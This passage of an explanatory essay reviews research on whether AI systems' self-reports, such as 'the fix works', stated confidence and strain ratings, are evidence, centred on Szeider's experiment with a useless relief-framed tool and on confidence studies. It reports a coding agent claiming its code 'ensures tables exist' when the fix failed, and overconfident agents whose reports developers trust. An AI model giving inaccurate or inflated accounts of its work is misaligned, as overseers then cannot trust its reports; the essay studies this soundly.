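# Whether AI systems' self-reports are evidence about their progress, competence and capability

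## What is a self-report, and what would make it evidence?

A self-report is a statement or rating that an AI system gives about its own state, the work it has done, its chances of success or its abilities. Most current examples come from large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, and from agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools so that they can edit files, run commands and read the results, often with nobody watching each step. The easiest way to learn how an agent's work is going is to read what it writes about that work, but whether that text is evidence of anything is disputed. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) argues that reports which shift with task-irrelevant wording "cannot serve as evidence about task progress, model competence, or functional capability". How far that is right depends on the kind of report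 and on what counts as evidence.

Suppose a coding agent has been working on a crash in a web shop's checkout page, and its final message reads, "The fix works. I am 90% sure. I am good at this kind of bug."

"The fix works" is a report of task progress. It is true or false now, and anyone can find out which by running the checkout.

An agent that says "I am 90% sure" about a fix is reporting its competence on that task, as a probability that its work is right. A single outcome cannot refute the report, because one in ten such fixes should fail even if the probability is accurate. Checking it requires collecting many such statements and counting how often the work was right.

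"I am good at this kind of bug" is a report of general capability. It covers bugs the agent has never seen, so checking it requires a success rate over many tasks. Somebody must first decide what "this kind" includes, such as whether it means all checkout crashes or only those with a clear error message. An agent can be right in one of these sentences and wrong in the others, since a poor debugger sometimes produces a good fix and reports it correctly.

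The message might also have included "this one is frustrating". That would be a report of an internal state, and running the checkout would not show whether it was true. Szeider collected such reports by having models rate their strain from 1 to 7 with every tool call. The ratings fell after the models used a tool that was described as giving relief but did nothing for the task.

"I am 90% sure" can describe a feeling of certainty or make a prediction. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' ability to monitor and regulate their own processing, separates these readings. Some studies test whether a model's expressed confidence matches its internal uncertainty, while an older line of work tests whether it matches accuracy. When internal uncertainty doesn't match accuracy, expressed confidence can't match both. Someone deciding whether to ship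 the checkout fix needs the prediction, so they need confidence that matches accuracy.

### Task state and internal state

The task state is the actual state of the task: what the agent has done, what works, and whether success is still possible. The internal state is the pattern of activity inside the model while it works on the task, whatever the task state is.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes a real case in which the difference matters. A user reported that a program was failing because database tables were missing. The agent added code to create the tables and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program look for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the user objected, the agent re-examined its code and found that the code discarded every block of database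 instructions because each began with a comment.

The task state here was that the agent had changed the code but the tables were still missing. Nobody recorded the internal state. The model's internal activity may have looked the same as it does after a successful repair, in which case even an accurate description of that activity would have misled the user. Or the activity may have carried some trace of the fault that never reached the text. We can't tell which from the transcript. Information about the task reaches a report only through the model's internal activity, so it can be lost between the task and the activity or between the activity and the words.

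### Faithful and merely plausible reports

Research on explaining models' decisions has a vocabulary for the second of those steps. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning. Their example is an extra component that learns from human-written explanations to write justifications for a model's decisions. The justifications will read well but may have no connection to how the model reached those decisions. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation that is wrong about the model.

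Szeider applies the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations of decisions to reports of states. A report is merely plausible, rather than faithful, when it sounds right in its context but doesn't reflect the state it claims to describe. Language models learn from human writing in which a finished repair comes with a sentence like "the fix works", so that sentence will sound right at the end of a repair whether or not the repair succeeded.

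Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspecting it, since anyone able to do so would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. A check of faithfulness has to be one that an explanation can fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites earlier research in which some explanation methods failed such a check. Their output stayed the same after researchers randomised the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so it did not describe the model.

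Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree that varies by task and input, rather than as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it goes wrong. Similarly, showing that self-reports fail in one setting does not establish how much evidence they provide in others.

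An unfaithful report can still be good evidence about whether a model's work is right. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words a model supposedly relied on. In fact, it highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Every one of these explanations is false, yet a user who noticed the pattern would know which answers to trust. Jacovi and Goldberg use the example to warn against inferring from users' success that explanations are faithful. Conversely, a faithful report of an internal state unrelated to the task is no evidence about the task.

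### The likelihood ratio

The standard measure of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a report if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

LR = P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false)

The odds that the claim is true after reading the report are the odds before reading it multiplied by the ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the report is no evidence for or against the claim.

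Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent attempts 100 fixes and 60 of them work. It writes "the fix works" after 57 of the 60 good fixes and 30 of the 40 bad ones, so it is about 1.27 times as likely (0.95 / 0.75) to write this after a good fix as after a bad one. Reading the message should raise a developer's estimate of the chance that the fix is good from 60% to 66% (57 out of 87), which makes it weak evidence. A second agent also succeeds 60 times out of 100, but writes the sentence after 57 good fixes and only 2 bad ones. Its ratio is 19, and its message should raise the estimate to about 97% (57 out of 59). A vendor's assurance that an agent "correctly reports 95% of its successful fixes" would be true of both agents, so it would not help anyone choose between them.

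The first agent's report is more informative when it omits "the fix works" than when it includes it. The agent omits the sentence after 3 good fixes and 10 bad ones, so the omission has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 and lowers the chance that the fix is good from 60% to 23%.

A likelihood ratio is specific to a report, a claim and a setting. An agent's report that "the fix works" may be strong evidence that it edited the file but weak evidence that the crash is gone. In the database case, the agent did make the edit. So it makes little sense to ask whether self-reports are evidence without specifying the claim.

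Under this definition, Szeider's "cannot serve as evidence" is a very strong claim, because it means the ratio is exactly 1. Elsewhere in the paper, Szeider makes the weaker claim that nobody should treat such reports as evidence without first testing their robustness. That claim is compatible with a ratio well above 1 that no one has yet measured.

### Calibration and discrimination

Reports such as "I am 90% sure" come with numbers, and two different properties decide what the numbers are worth. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual success rates: of all the tasks on which an agent states 90%, nine in ten should succeed. The usual score is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into groups with similar stated probabilities, takes the gap between the average stated probability and the success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting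 each group by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |success rate in g − average stated probability in g|

Here n_g is the number of predictions in group g and N the total. Zero is perfect.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks successes above failures. The usual measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

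Here are ten invented predictions from each of two agents, on ten tasks of which both complete the same five.

| Tasks | Outcome | Agent A states | Agent B states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | success | 50% | 95% |
| 5 | success | 50% | 85% |
| 6 | failure | 50% | 95% |
| 7–10 | failure | 50% | 85% |

Agent A states 50% every time and succeeds half the time, so its ECE is 0. Every comparison between a success and a failure is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its reports are perfectly calibrated but don't help find the five bad results.

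Agent B is badly overconfident. Where it states 95%, four of five tasks succeed, a gap of 15 points; where it states 85%, one of five succeeds, a gap of 65. Its ECE is 0.40. But there are 25 ways to pair a success with a failure. The success has the higher score in 16 of them and ties in 8, which makes an AUROC of 20/25, or 0.8. In terms of evidence, a "95%" from agent B turns up after four of five successes and one of five failures, so its likelihood ratio is 4. A "50%" from agent A has a ratio of 1. (Ten predictions would be far too few to establish any of this about a real agent.)

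Anyone with a record of outcomes can correct agent B's reports by reading "95%" as 80% and "85%" as 20%. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) uses the same idea to decide when a model should pass a case to a human expert. Its method sorts confidence scores into levels and estimates from outcomes how accurate the model is at each level, so the scores need not be calibrated. Relabelling can't make agent A's reports more informative, because agent A always reports the same confidence.

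Calibration still matters for claims about an average, such as "I am good at this kind of bug." Agent A's modest figure is right about that average, while agent B's figures are far too high. Discrimination matters more for choosing which fixes to inspect.

Good calibration on average can also hide large errors. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) inferred models' estimates of their own accuracy from how often the models handed decisions to a person, rather than from stated numbers. For OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the average estimate was 80% and the actual accuracy was 78%. The averages were close because errors in individual conditions cancelled out, with estimates ranging from 38 points too low on loan applications to 27 points too high on spotting toxic comments.

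The literature does not always use these terms consistently. Liu and colleagues at one point list AUROC among "typical calibration measures", so it is worth checking which metric supports a claim that a model is "well calibrated".

### Who acts on these reports

Some developers rely on agents' reports, though to varying degrees. Yang and colleagues describe workflows in which a developer hands off a task and comes back to a report. Where people review code only minimally, that report may be the main basis for accepting the work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the authors' own company, and found that they rarely watched agents at work and relied on review afterwards. One read and approved every line. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. A third complained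 that an agent was wrong about its reasons roughly a tenth of the time and "very confident, so you don't get to know", meaning that its confidence did not help the developer discriminate between correct and incorrect explanations.

Other agents also rely on reports, and they may have less chance to notice errors. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a set-up for long tasks in which a new agent takes over with an empty memory and a structured handoff that gives the previous agent's state and next steps. If the handoff wrongly lists the checkout fix as done, the new agent builds on that mistake.

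Some systems escalate to a person when their confidence is low, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju calculate the cut-off. If asking a person costs c and a wrong action costs w, the agent should act alone only when its chance of being right is at least 1 − c/w. If an error costs four times as much as asking, the cut-off is 75%. An agent that always overestimates its chance of being right by 20 points will then act alone even when its real chance is as low as 55%. When its real chance is 60%, acting alone has an expected cost of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 times the cost of asking.

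Some such systems measure the model's confidence from its output instead of relying on what the model says about itself. *LoMASA* (2026) describes a sales assistant that passes doubtful cases to a person, using thresholds on the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. The paper cites earlier findings that confidence expressed in words tends to be too high.

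## Do models' reports change when only irrelevant wording changes?

A report about a task should depend on the task. If someone changes words in the context that have no bearing on the task, the report should stay the same, and Szeider calls this property semantic invariance. Szeider (2026), in *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, a set of lecture slides, puts the test in one line: "if nothing changes, the report shouldn't either." For a report r, a task state s, and two wordings w and w′ whose differences don't matter to the task, a semantically invariant model satisfies

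P(r | s, w) = P(r | s, w′)

Models choose their words partly at random, so the test compares distributions over many reports. One rating that differs from the last means little.

A model can pass with worthless reports, for instance by giving the lowest strain score on every occasion. So Szeider treats invariance as necessary for a faithful report but not sufficient. (The term has another use: de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, apply it to reasoning that stays stable when someone rewords the problem.)

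Researchers already knew that wording affects models' answers to questionnaires. *Don't Ask* (2026) lists earlier studies in which answers changed with the order and labels of the options, or became more socially desirable when a model could infer that someone was assessing it. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) tested whether prompts that mean the same thing get consistent answers on a welfare scale, which covers matters such as autonomy and purpose in life. Szeider instead collected reports from agents partway through a task, and changed the wording of a tool rather than that of the question.

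### An impossible task and a useless tool

Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, told agents to submit data through a tool that rejected every submission and gave a new reason each time: the entry was too short, needed a number, had the wrong format or lacked a field. A run lasted about 50 tool calls.

With every call, the agent had to describe its current state with a short label in its own words and give an aversiveness rating from 1 ("at ease") through 4 ("moderate strain") to 7 ("maximum distress"). The agent gave the rating before seeing the call's result.

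In the treatment condition, the agent also had a tool named reset_state, which was framed as offering relief. According to its description, the tool "clears internal buffers and restores equilibrium". Calling it returned a message that the system was back at baseline, but it reset nothing and only added text to the context. Control agents had a neutral tool named check_status, which returned a message that all services were running normally. In both conditions, the agent decided whether and when to call the extra tool. Szeider compared the rating an agent gave with that call to the rating it gave with its next call.

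The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4, all current in late 2025. Each did ten runs in each condition, and none of the 80 runs in the main comparison succeeded.

The task had to be impossible so that progress couldn't explain the result. If an agent could succeed, a lower strain rating after it called the relief tool might mean that it had worked out how to pass the checker. Here the chance of success was zero both before and after the call. Failures accumulate as a run goes on, but that gives an agent a reason to report more strain, so it can't explain a lower rating. Repeated failure also pushes the ratings up, which leaves room for them to drop.

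Because the experiment's design produced no successes, it can't show whether an agent would have rated its strain differently when the work was going well, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for success from these runs.

### How far the ratings fell

Ratings dropped by an average of 1.17 points after the relief-framed tool. The drop was significant in all four models, though much smaller in GPT-5.1 than in the others. In every model, ratings changed less after the neutral tool.

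| Model | Relief tool: cases | Relief tool: change | Neutral tool: cases | Neutral tool: change | Interaction (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64 | −0.38 | 59 | −0.08 | −0.27 (−0.62 to 0.08) | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31 | −1.48 | 10 | 0.00 | −1.42 (−1.79 to −1.05) | < 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | −1.52 | 11 | −0.30 | −1.24 (−2.35 to −0.13) | 0.028 |
| Grok 4 | 159 | −1.38 | 48 | −0.57 | −0.77 (−1.54 to 0.00) | 0.050 |

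The interaction is the most important figure for semantic invariance. It estimates how much further ratings fell after the relief tool than after the neutral one, using a statistical model with a separate baseline for each run. Ratings might fall partly because an AI model does something other than submit data, or gets a message that isn't a rejection. Both tools allow this, so the interaction removes its effect. Across all four AI models, the interaction is −0.87, with an interval from −1.27 to −0.47.

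Szeider counts three of the four models as showing a significant effect of the framing, but Grok is a borderline case because its interval ends at zero. Grok's ratings also fell significantly after the neutral tool, by about two fifths as much as after the relief tool. If the usual threshold of 0.05 is divided by four to account for the four tests, only Opus shows a significant effect. The pooled result is much better supported than the individual results for Gemini and Grok.

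GPT-5.1 may be less of an exception than it seems. Its average rating when it called the relief tool was 2.08, and the lowest possible rating is 1, so it could fall by at most 1.08 points. It fell by about a third of that. Opus started at 4.00 and fell about half of the way to 1, while Gemini and Grok each fell about two fifths of the way. Measured this way, the four models look more alike, although GPT-5.1's drop still can't be distinguished from the small change after the neutral tool.

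The lower ratings lasted for several calls. Five calls after using the relief tool, Opus still averaged 2.67, and Gemini averaged 3.21, down from 4.66 when it called the tool. Nearly all of the drop remained for both. Grok's average fell from 4.52 to 3.14, then rose back to 3.84 by the fifth call. Grok's figures are harder to interpret because it used the tool on nearly a third of its calls, so many of those five-call stretches probably include another use.

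Szeider found no significant shift in the free-text labels, so the evidence that irrelevant wording changes reports comes only from the numerical ratings. The labels may really have been more stable, but short phrases in a model's own words are also harder to compare than ratings, and ten runs per condition are too few to detect a modest change.

The wording affected what the models did as well as what they reported. Opus, Gemini and Grok each used the relief tool about three times as often as the neutral one. GPT-5.1 used the two about equally.

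### Which words did it?

The relief tool has soothing text in both its description, which an agent can read from the start, and its response, which the agent sees only after calling the tool. To separate their effects, Szeider ran two more conditions, one that made only the response neutral and another that made only the description neutral.

| Model | Both relief-framed | Description only | Response only | Both neutral |
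|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.49 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | −1.14 | −0.90 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −1.65 | −1.61 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −1.59 | −0.63 | −0.57 |

Szeider concludes that the tool's description is the main cause of the lower ratings. That fits GPT-5.1 and Grok, in which a soothing response had hardly any effect beyond that of the neutral tool. In Opus the description had the larger effect, but a soothing response alone still lowered ratings by 0.90. Gemini's ratings fell by about the same amount whether the description, the response or both were soothing. All four models therefore gave lower ratings when only the description was soothing, but only Opus and Gemini clearly did so when only the response was.

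One proposed mechanism is anchoring, in which the mere presence of words such as "baseline" and "equilibrium" lowers the next rating. Szeider thinks the ablation counts against this, since the tool's response is full of such words yet has a smaller effect than the tool's description. The argument isn't very strong, because the description has such words too. A better reason to doubt simple anchoring is that the description is in the context for the whole run, so the presence of its words alone can't make the rating after the call lower than the one before it. The change between the two ratings is that the agent has used a tool that is supposed to restore it.

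Two other explanations fit this better. The models may infer which rating the experimenter expects after a reset, or they may keep their text consistent with their own earlier choice to seek relief. The four models are also thought to have been trained on human preferences, which Szeider suggests may favour plausible reports over faithful ones. This remains a guess because the experiment included no model without such training. The ratings also don't show whether the models' internal state changed when the ratings did.

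### Telling the models to ignore the wording

If the models are only doing what the tool description implies, explicitly telling them not to should stop them. Szeider added a sentence to the system prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives at the start) that told the models to base their ratings only on task outcomes and to treat any talk of strain or baseline as cosmetic.

Grok used the relief tool 187 times under this instruction, and its ratings fell by 1.12 points, not significantly less than the 1.38 points without the instruction. Gemini's estimated drop grew from 1.52 to 2.41, but this overstates the change because the estimate weights every run equally, and one run supplied 17 of the 45 cases, with almost no drop in any of them. The plain average over all cases was 1.71, close to the original 1.52. Both models still lowered their ratings, although they had been told to consider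 only the task outcomes, which stayed as bad as before.

Opus stopped using the tool, going from 32 uses in the original condition to none in ten runs. Its average rating was 3.53, close to the control condition's 3.65 and above the original condition's 3.01, as expected for a model that never took the supposed remedy. These runs can't show whether its ratings would have fallen had it used the tool. GPT-5.1 used it only 16 times, and the estimated change of −0.48 has an interval from nearly two points below zero to nearly one above. As far as ratings are concerned, the instruction therefore failed in two models and was not tested in the other two.

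The result shows that one sentence in the system prompt doesn't cancel the effect in Gemini and Grok. Szeider takes this as evidence that the models aren't simply following instructions. But a model given two conflicting hints may follow the more vivid one, so the ratings could still come from complying with the tool's description.

### Would the ratings have fallen anyway?

The main weakness of the design is that the models chose when to call the extra tool. Ratings could therefore fall after a call because of regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high reading to be followed by a lower one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's rating varies at random and is 3 nine times out of ten and 5 otherwise. If the agent calls the tool whenever its rating is 5, the next rating will average 3.2 even if the tool has no effect. That drop of 1.8 points is larger than any in the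 main comparison.

Szeider uses a neutral tool, which checks the system's status, to control for regression to the mean. The models chose when to call that tool too, so regression to the mean should affect both tools, but only the relief tool was followed by large drops. This control works if the models called the two tools at similar moments, which they may not have done. A tool described as restoring equilibrium is an obvious choice when strain is high, whereas a model might check the system's status at any time. If the agent in the example called the status tool at random moments, the average change would be zero. The relief tool would then appear to beat the neutral tool by 1.8 points, although its wording had affected only the timing of the calls. Ruling this out would require comparing relief and neutral calls that were preceded by similar ratings.

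The condition with a neutral description and a relief response gives a cleaner comparison. Until an agent has used the tool once, it can't distinguish this condition from the control, so it has no reason to time its first call differently. Yet the drop was 0.90 in Opus, compared with none in the control, and 1.61 in Gemini, compared with 0.30. This reasoning holds only for the first call, because an agent that has read the soothing response can time its later calls accordingly. Gemini used this version of the tool 72 times in ten runs, so at least 62 of those uses came after the first use in a run.

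Comparing whole stretches of a run rules out well-timed calls as an explanation, because the experimenter assigned the conditions and the models did not choose which calls to include. Szeider compared average ratings in the first ten calls with those from call 41 onwards. In Grok, ratings rose by 2.78 points in the control condition and by 1.26 when the relief tool was available. The rises were 1.60 and 0.65 in Opus, 1.74 and 0.47 in GPT-5.1, and 0.75 and 0.62 in Gemini, where the two conditions barely differed. These figures are also the best sign that wording mattered in GPT-5.1, whose before-and-after result was very weak. With only ten runs in each condition, though, a few unusual runs could account for much of the difference.

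The persistence of the drops doesn't answer this objection, because regression to the mean also predicts lasting drops. After a chance peak, a rating returns to its usual level and stays there. A run in Szeider's slides is better evidence. Grok's rating climbs over a series of failed submissions, drops after the relief tool and climbs again. A random peak wouldn't build gradually like this, but this is only one run, picked as an illustration.

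Opus used the neutral tool, which has no soothing text, only ten times and Gemini only eleven, so there is little evidence of how either model behaves after using it. *Sticks and Stones*, a study of how praise and threats in prompts affect models' accuracy, criticises claims about language models that rest on fewer than 50 observations per cell. Five of the eight cells in Szeider's main comparison have fewer than 50. Even the larger cells hold less information than their size suggests, because Grok's 159 cases come from ten runs, and within a run the model can see its earlier ratings when it gives a new one.

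There is good evidence that wording affects Opus's ratings, and it probably affects ratings in the group as a whole. The size of the effect after allowing for timing is uncertain. Repeating the experiment with the relief message inserted at random points would take little effort and resolve much of this uncertainty.

### Related experiments and the missing replication

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a repeat, or any replication of the experiment on models released that year. Several studies are relevant to parts of it.

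In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) put Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, through scripted conversations in which the user rejected its answers. They paired each with a neutral conversation that had the same task and number of turns. A second model, which wasn't told which conversation was which, scored the frustration in Gemma's replies from 0 to 10. Four rejections of its answers to ordinary requests raised the average score from 0.33 to 4.58, and the score rose in all twelve scenarios. Regression to the mean can't explain the increase, because the experimenters decided when the rejections happened.

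Gemma also answered a standard human questionnaire on negative feelings in a side branch of the conversation, so the questions and answers did not appear in the main one. Szeider's agents, by contrast, could see a growing record of their own ratings. After a final neutral turn, Gemma's replies no longer sounded frustrated, but its questionnaire score was still raised, so a model's tone and self-report can differ. The study does not test semantic invariance, though, because "Still wrong. Think harder." is a comment on the work, even where the work was fine.

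The mandatory scale may produce some of the strain it measures. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) gave models impossible puzzles and rejected their answers in varied, neutral words. Only the Gemma and Gemini families showed strong negative emotion there, though frustration scores also rose from turn to turn in Phi-4-Multimodal. Yet in Szeider's experiment, Opus and Grok averaged 4 or more when they called the relief tool. The tasks and models differ, but Szeider's agents had to enter a number between "at ease" and "maximum distress", even if they would not otherwise have mentioned distress.

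Larger changes in wording move scores further. Inc. Russia reports an experiment at the University of Luxembourg that cast ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as psychotherapy clients and then gave them an anxiety questionnaire. When the questioning was warm and therapeutic, scores reached the range that indicates moderate or severe anxiety in people in 80% of sessions. When it resembled cognitive behavioural therapy, they did so in 96%. A neutral style lowered the scores, but the themes in the models' accounts of their training mostly stayed the same. Claude, included for comparison, repeatedly declined the role. The other models may have been acting out the role they were assigned. Magdalena Wekenborg, a biopsychologist in Dresden who used text to induce sadness and stress in chatbots, allows for the same possibility in her own results. She says in Nautilus' *Does Your Chatbot Need a Therapist?* that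 a model might recognise the study design and try to please, and that "we don't know".

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) tracked how models described themselves through successive stages of training and found that a formatting change affected their answers more than any deliberate rewording did. Chat models normally receive their input with markers that show whose turn it is to speak. When Šekrst left these out, the trained models mostly stopped describing themselves as they had been trained to. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than those behind commercial assistants, so the size of the effect may not be the same in larger models.

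Szeider kept the task state constant but could not observe the internal state. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad intervened directly on the internal activity of three open models and kept that intervention the same while changing the worked examples in the prompt. The reports moved towards the answers in the examples. They moved less when the prompt explicitly tied the report to the intervention, which suggests that careful wording of the request can restore some stability.

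The closest evidence for a 2026 model is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which sets out its safety tests. *Section 5*, an outside summary of the chapter on model welfare, says that automated interviewers asked seven generations of models leading questions about their circumstances, and that Mythos Preview gave the most consistent answers and was the hardest to nudge. Newer models may be harder to sway, but a leading question is more obvious pressure than a line in a tool description, and a model could learn to resist one without resisting the other. A model may also give steady answers because it was trained to give them, so Šekrst would count steady reports as evidence only if the model had not been trained to keep them steady across framings.

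The agents in the impossible task rated only their strain, and none of these experiments asked an agent how likely it was to succeed. Szeider recommends running the same test on confidence, for instance by sending a message that reads "calibration complete" but changes nothing.

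## Does stated confidence change in the same way?

Szeider's agents could have reported less strain after using the relief tool and still put their chance of success at zero, because a strain score is not an estimate of whether a submission will pass or of how good the agent is at such tasks. A conclusion about progress and competence therefore needs evidence from reports of those things. Stated confidence is the easiest of these reports to test because an agent can give it as a number, and three research groups published tests of it in 2026.

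### Criticism, approval and irrelevant text

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested whether two measures of a model's confidence rise and fall together from one question to the next. They used 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. For stated confidence, a model answered a question with a fixed list of options and rated its belief in the answer from 0 to 10. The internal measure was the answer probability, the probability the model assigns to the option it picked, which anyone running an open model can read directly. This probability can also be badly calibrated, so Zhang and colleagues don't treat it as a true measure of the model's uncertainty.

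They mostly don't, with an average correlation of 0.135, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Models tuned to follow instructions had a slightly higher correlation than untuned base models (0.172 against 0.118), though the difference could be chance. Their stated confidence was clearly worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.287 against 0.191. Part of the problem is that many models give nearly every answer a score close to the top of the scale, which leaves little room to mark one answer as less certain than another.

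*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation. In two models with 3 billion parameters, it traced inflated confidence in wrong answers to a small set of components in the middle and later layers. Largely the same components were responsible across different sets of questions. If these components raise stated confidence whatever the subject, that confidence will carry little information about any particular answer.

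To test the effect of wording, Zhang and colleagues ran each of three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on eight tasks, and put short remarks before the task in the prompt. Some remarks criticised the model's earlier answers, some praised them ("Your last answer was perfect"), and others were nonsense ("Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy"). In another version of the prompt, they told the model to make its stated confidence reflect its own output probabilities.

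| Added text | Average stated confidence (0–10) | Correlation with answer probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.266 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.146 |
| Approval | 8.81 | 0.130 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.178 |
| Instruction to reflect probabilities | 8.40 | 0.223 |

Average confidence rose by 0.18 to 0.38 points, a small change on a ten-point scale. The correlation changed more, falling by a third after irrelevant remarks and by about half after approval. With a threshold adjusted for four comparisons, only approval clearly raised confidence, and only criticism and irrelevant remarks clearly weakened the correlation. Still, confidence rose and the correlation fell after all three kinds of remark.

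The models may have been responding more to the presence of extra text than to its content. Praise and criticism could be relevant to confidence, because a model's record on earlier questions is some guide to its chances on the next. But criticism should then have lowered confidence, and it raised it. The toaster remark has no bearing on the task, yet it affected confidence about as much as criticism did.

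The instruction to reflect the answer probabilities made no significant difference to either column, but base models have had no training in following instructions, so an assistant might do better. The base models' confidence shifted without any training on human preferences, so that training, which Szeider suspected, can't be the only cause of such effects.

Even the scores in formatting examples affect the confidence scores models give. When Zhang and colleagues showed models sample answers with very high confidence scores, the models mostly replied with scores from 8 to 10. When two samples had the same score, the models' scores bunched together and the correlation fell. Two neighbouring scores, such as 5 and 6, worked better.

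Stated confidence could correlate highly with the model's internal answer probability and still be a poor guide to whether the answer is right. On a task about humorous misspellings of film and band names, the two measures agreed relatively well although accuracy was low. Zhang and colleagues suspect that both may have followed how familiar the names looked.

For the test of added remarks, the published results give the average stated confidence and the correlation, but not whether the remarks changed the models' answers or answer probabilities. Both might have changed. Just asking base models for a confidence score lowered their average answer probability from 0.617 to 0.596 or 0.569, depending on the prompt. If a remark leads a model to a different answer, a different confidence may be appropriate.

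### The same reasoning in different contexts

An experiment that keeps the model's work fixed avoids this problem. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) tested five models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. When 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare (a token is a word or part of one) came before each olympiad maths problem, all five models reasoned more briefly and got fewer problems right. Qwen3.5-27B used 43% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%.

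Those models had done different work in each context, so asking how confident they were would not have fairly tested semantic invariance. Rodionov and colleagues therefore separated the reasoning from the context in which a model rated it. They had another model, Qwen3-32B, work on 500 maths problems, giving it each problem alone, after a passage of Shakespeare, or after an unrelated problem in the same chat. They cut the last 64 tokens from each piece of reasoning and placed the rest in several contexts. Then they inserted a line that made the model choose one of ten phrases for its confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model always gave its most probable phrase, so random sampling could not account for any difference.

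This is how often it chose "Almost certain":

| Reasoning written with | Rated with problem alone | Rated after 128 tokens of Shakespeare | Rated after 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare | Rated after an unrelated problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| Shakespeare | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% | 64.4% |
| Unrelated problem | 46.8% | 55.5% | 86.7% | 70.5% |

Within each row, the problems and the reasoning are identical, including any mistakes, so the quality of the work can't explain why the ratings differ. The reasoning is unfinished, and the context could affect how it ends, but irrelevant text made the models in the main experiment less accurate. A good forecast would therefore have gone down, whereas confidence went up in every row.

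When the model's reasoning mentioned the Shakespeare at all, it briefly dismissed the text as irrelevant and returned to the maths. Wording can evidently affect a model's report even when the model recognises it as irrelevant. Similarly, Szeider's instruction to ignore talk of strain did not stop the drops in Gemini and Grok.

Comparing the rows shows that confidence also depended on the reasoning itself. With only the problem in view, the model was "almost certain" of 62.0% of the solutions it had begun without distraction, but of only 41.2% of those it had begun after Shakespeare. After 16,000 tokens, the difference shrank from 21 points to 5, perhaps only because nearly all the ratings had reached the top of the scale. When Rodionov and colleagues kept only the first half of the reasoning, ratings were lower overall and the difference was 21 points in both contexts. They did not check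 the ratings against correct answers, so it is unknown whether the long context also made the model worse at telling good solutions from bad ones.

The percentages in the table make the shift look larger than it is. The model nearly always chose between the top two phrases, which stand for probabilities of 80–90% and 90–100%. If each phrase is counted as the middle of its range, the rise in "almost certain" answers from 62.0% to 90.4% raises average confidence by only about 3 points out of 100. On a scale from 0 to 99, the model usually chose 98 or 99, and the share of 99s rose from 85.9% to 90.4%, which hardly changed the average.

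However, a small shift in confidence can greatly change how many solutions a system accepts if it uses a cut-off. If the cut-off were "almost certain", the system would accept 62 out of 100 solutions in the clean context and 90 of the same 100 after the Shakespeare. If it were 75%, the system would accept nearly all of them in both contexts.

The context also changed the model's behaviour. When Rodionov and colleagues let it continue from the same cut-off reasoning, it finished within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases with the problem alone and in 46% after 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. With the Shakespeare, it also wrote "wait", a common sign that it was about to check something, less than half as often. Its higher confidence may therefore reflect more than a change in how it uses the rating scale.

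### Rewording the instructions

Ordinary rewording has a smaller effect. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of estimating the confidence of 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on four sets of factual questions. They kept each question the same and varied the instruction around it in ten ways, for example by replacing "answer the question" with "provide an answer to the question". They then asked for the model's confidence in a separate message.

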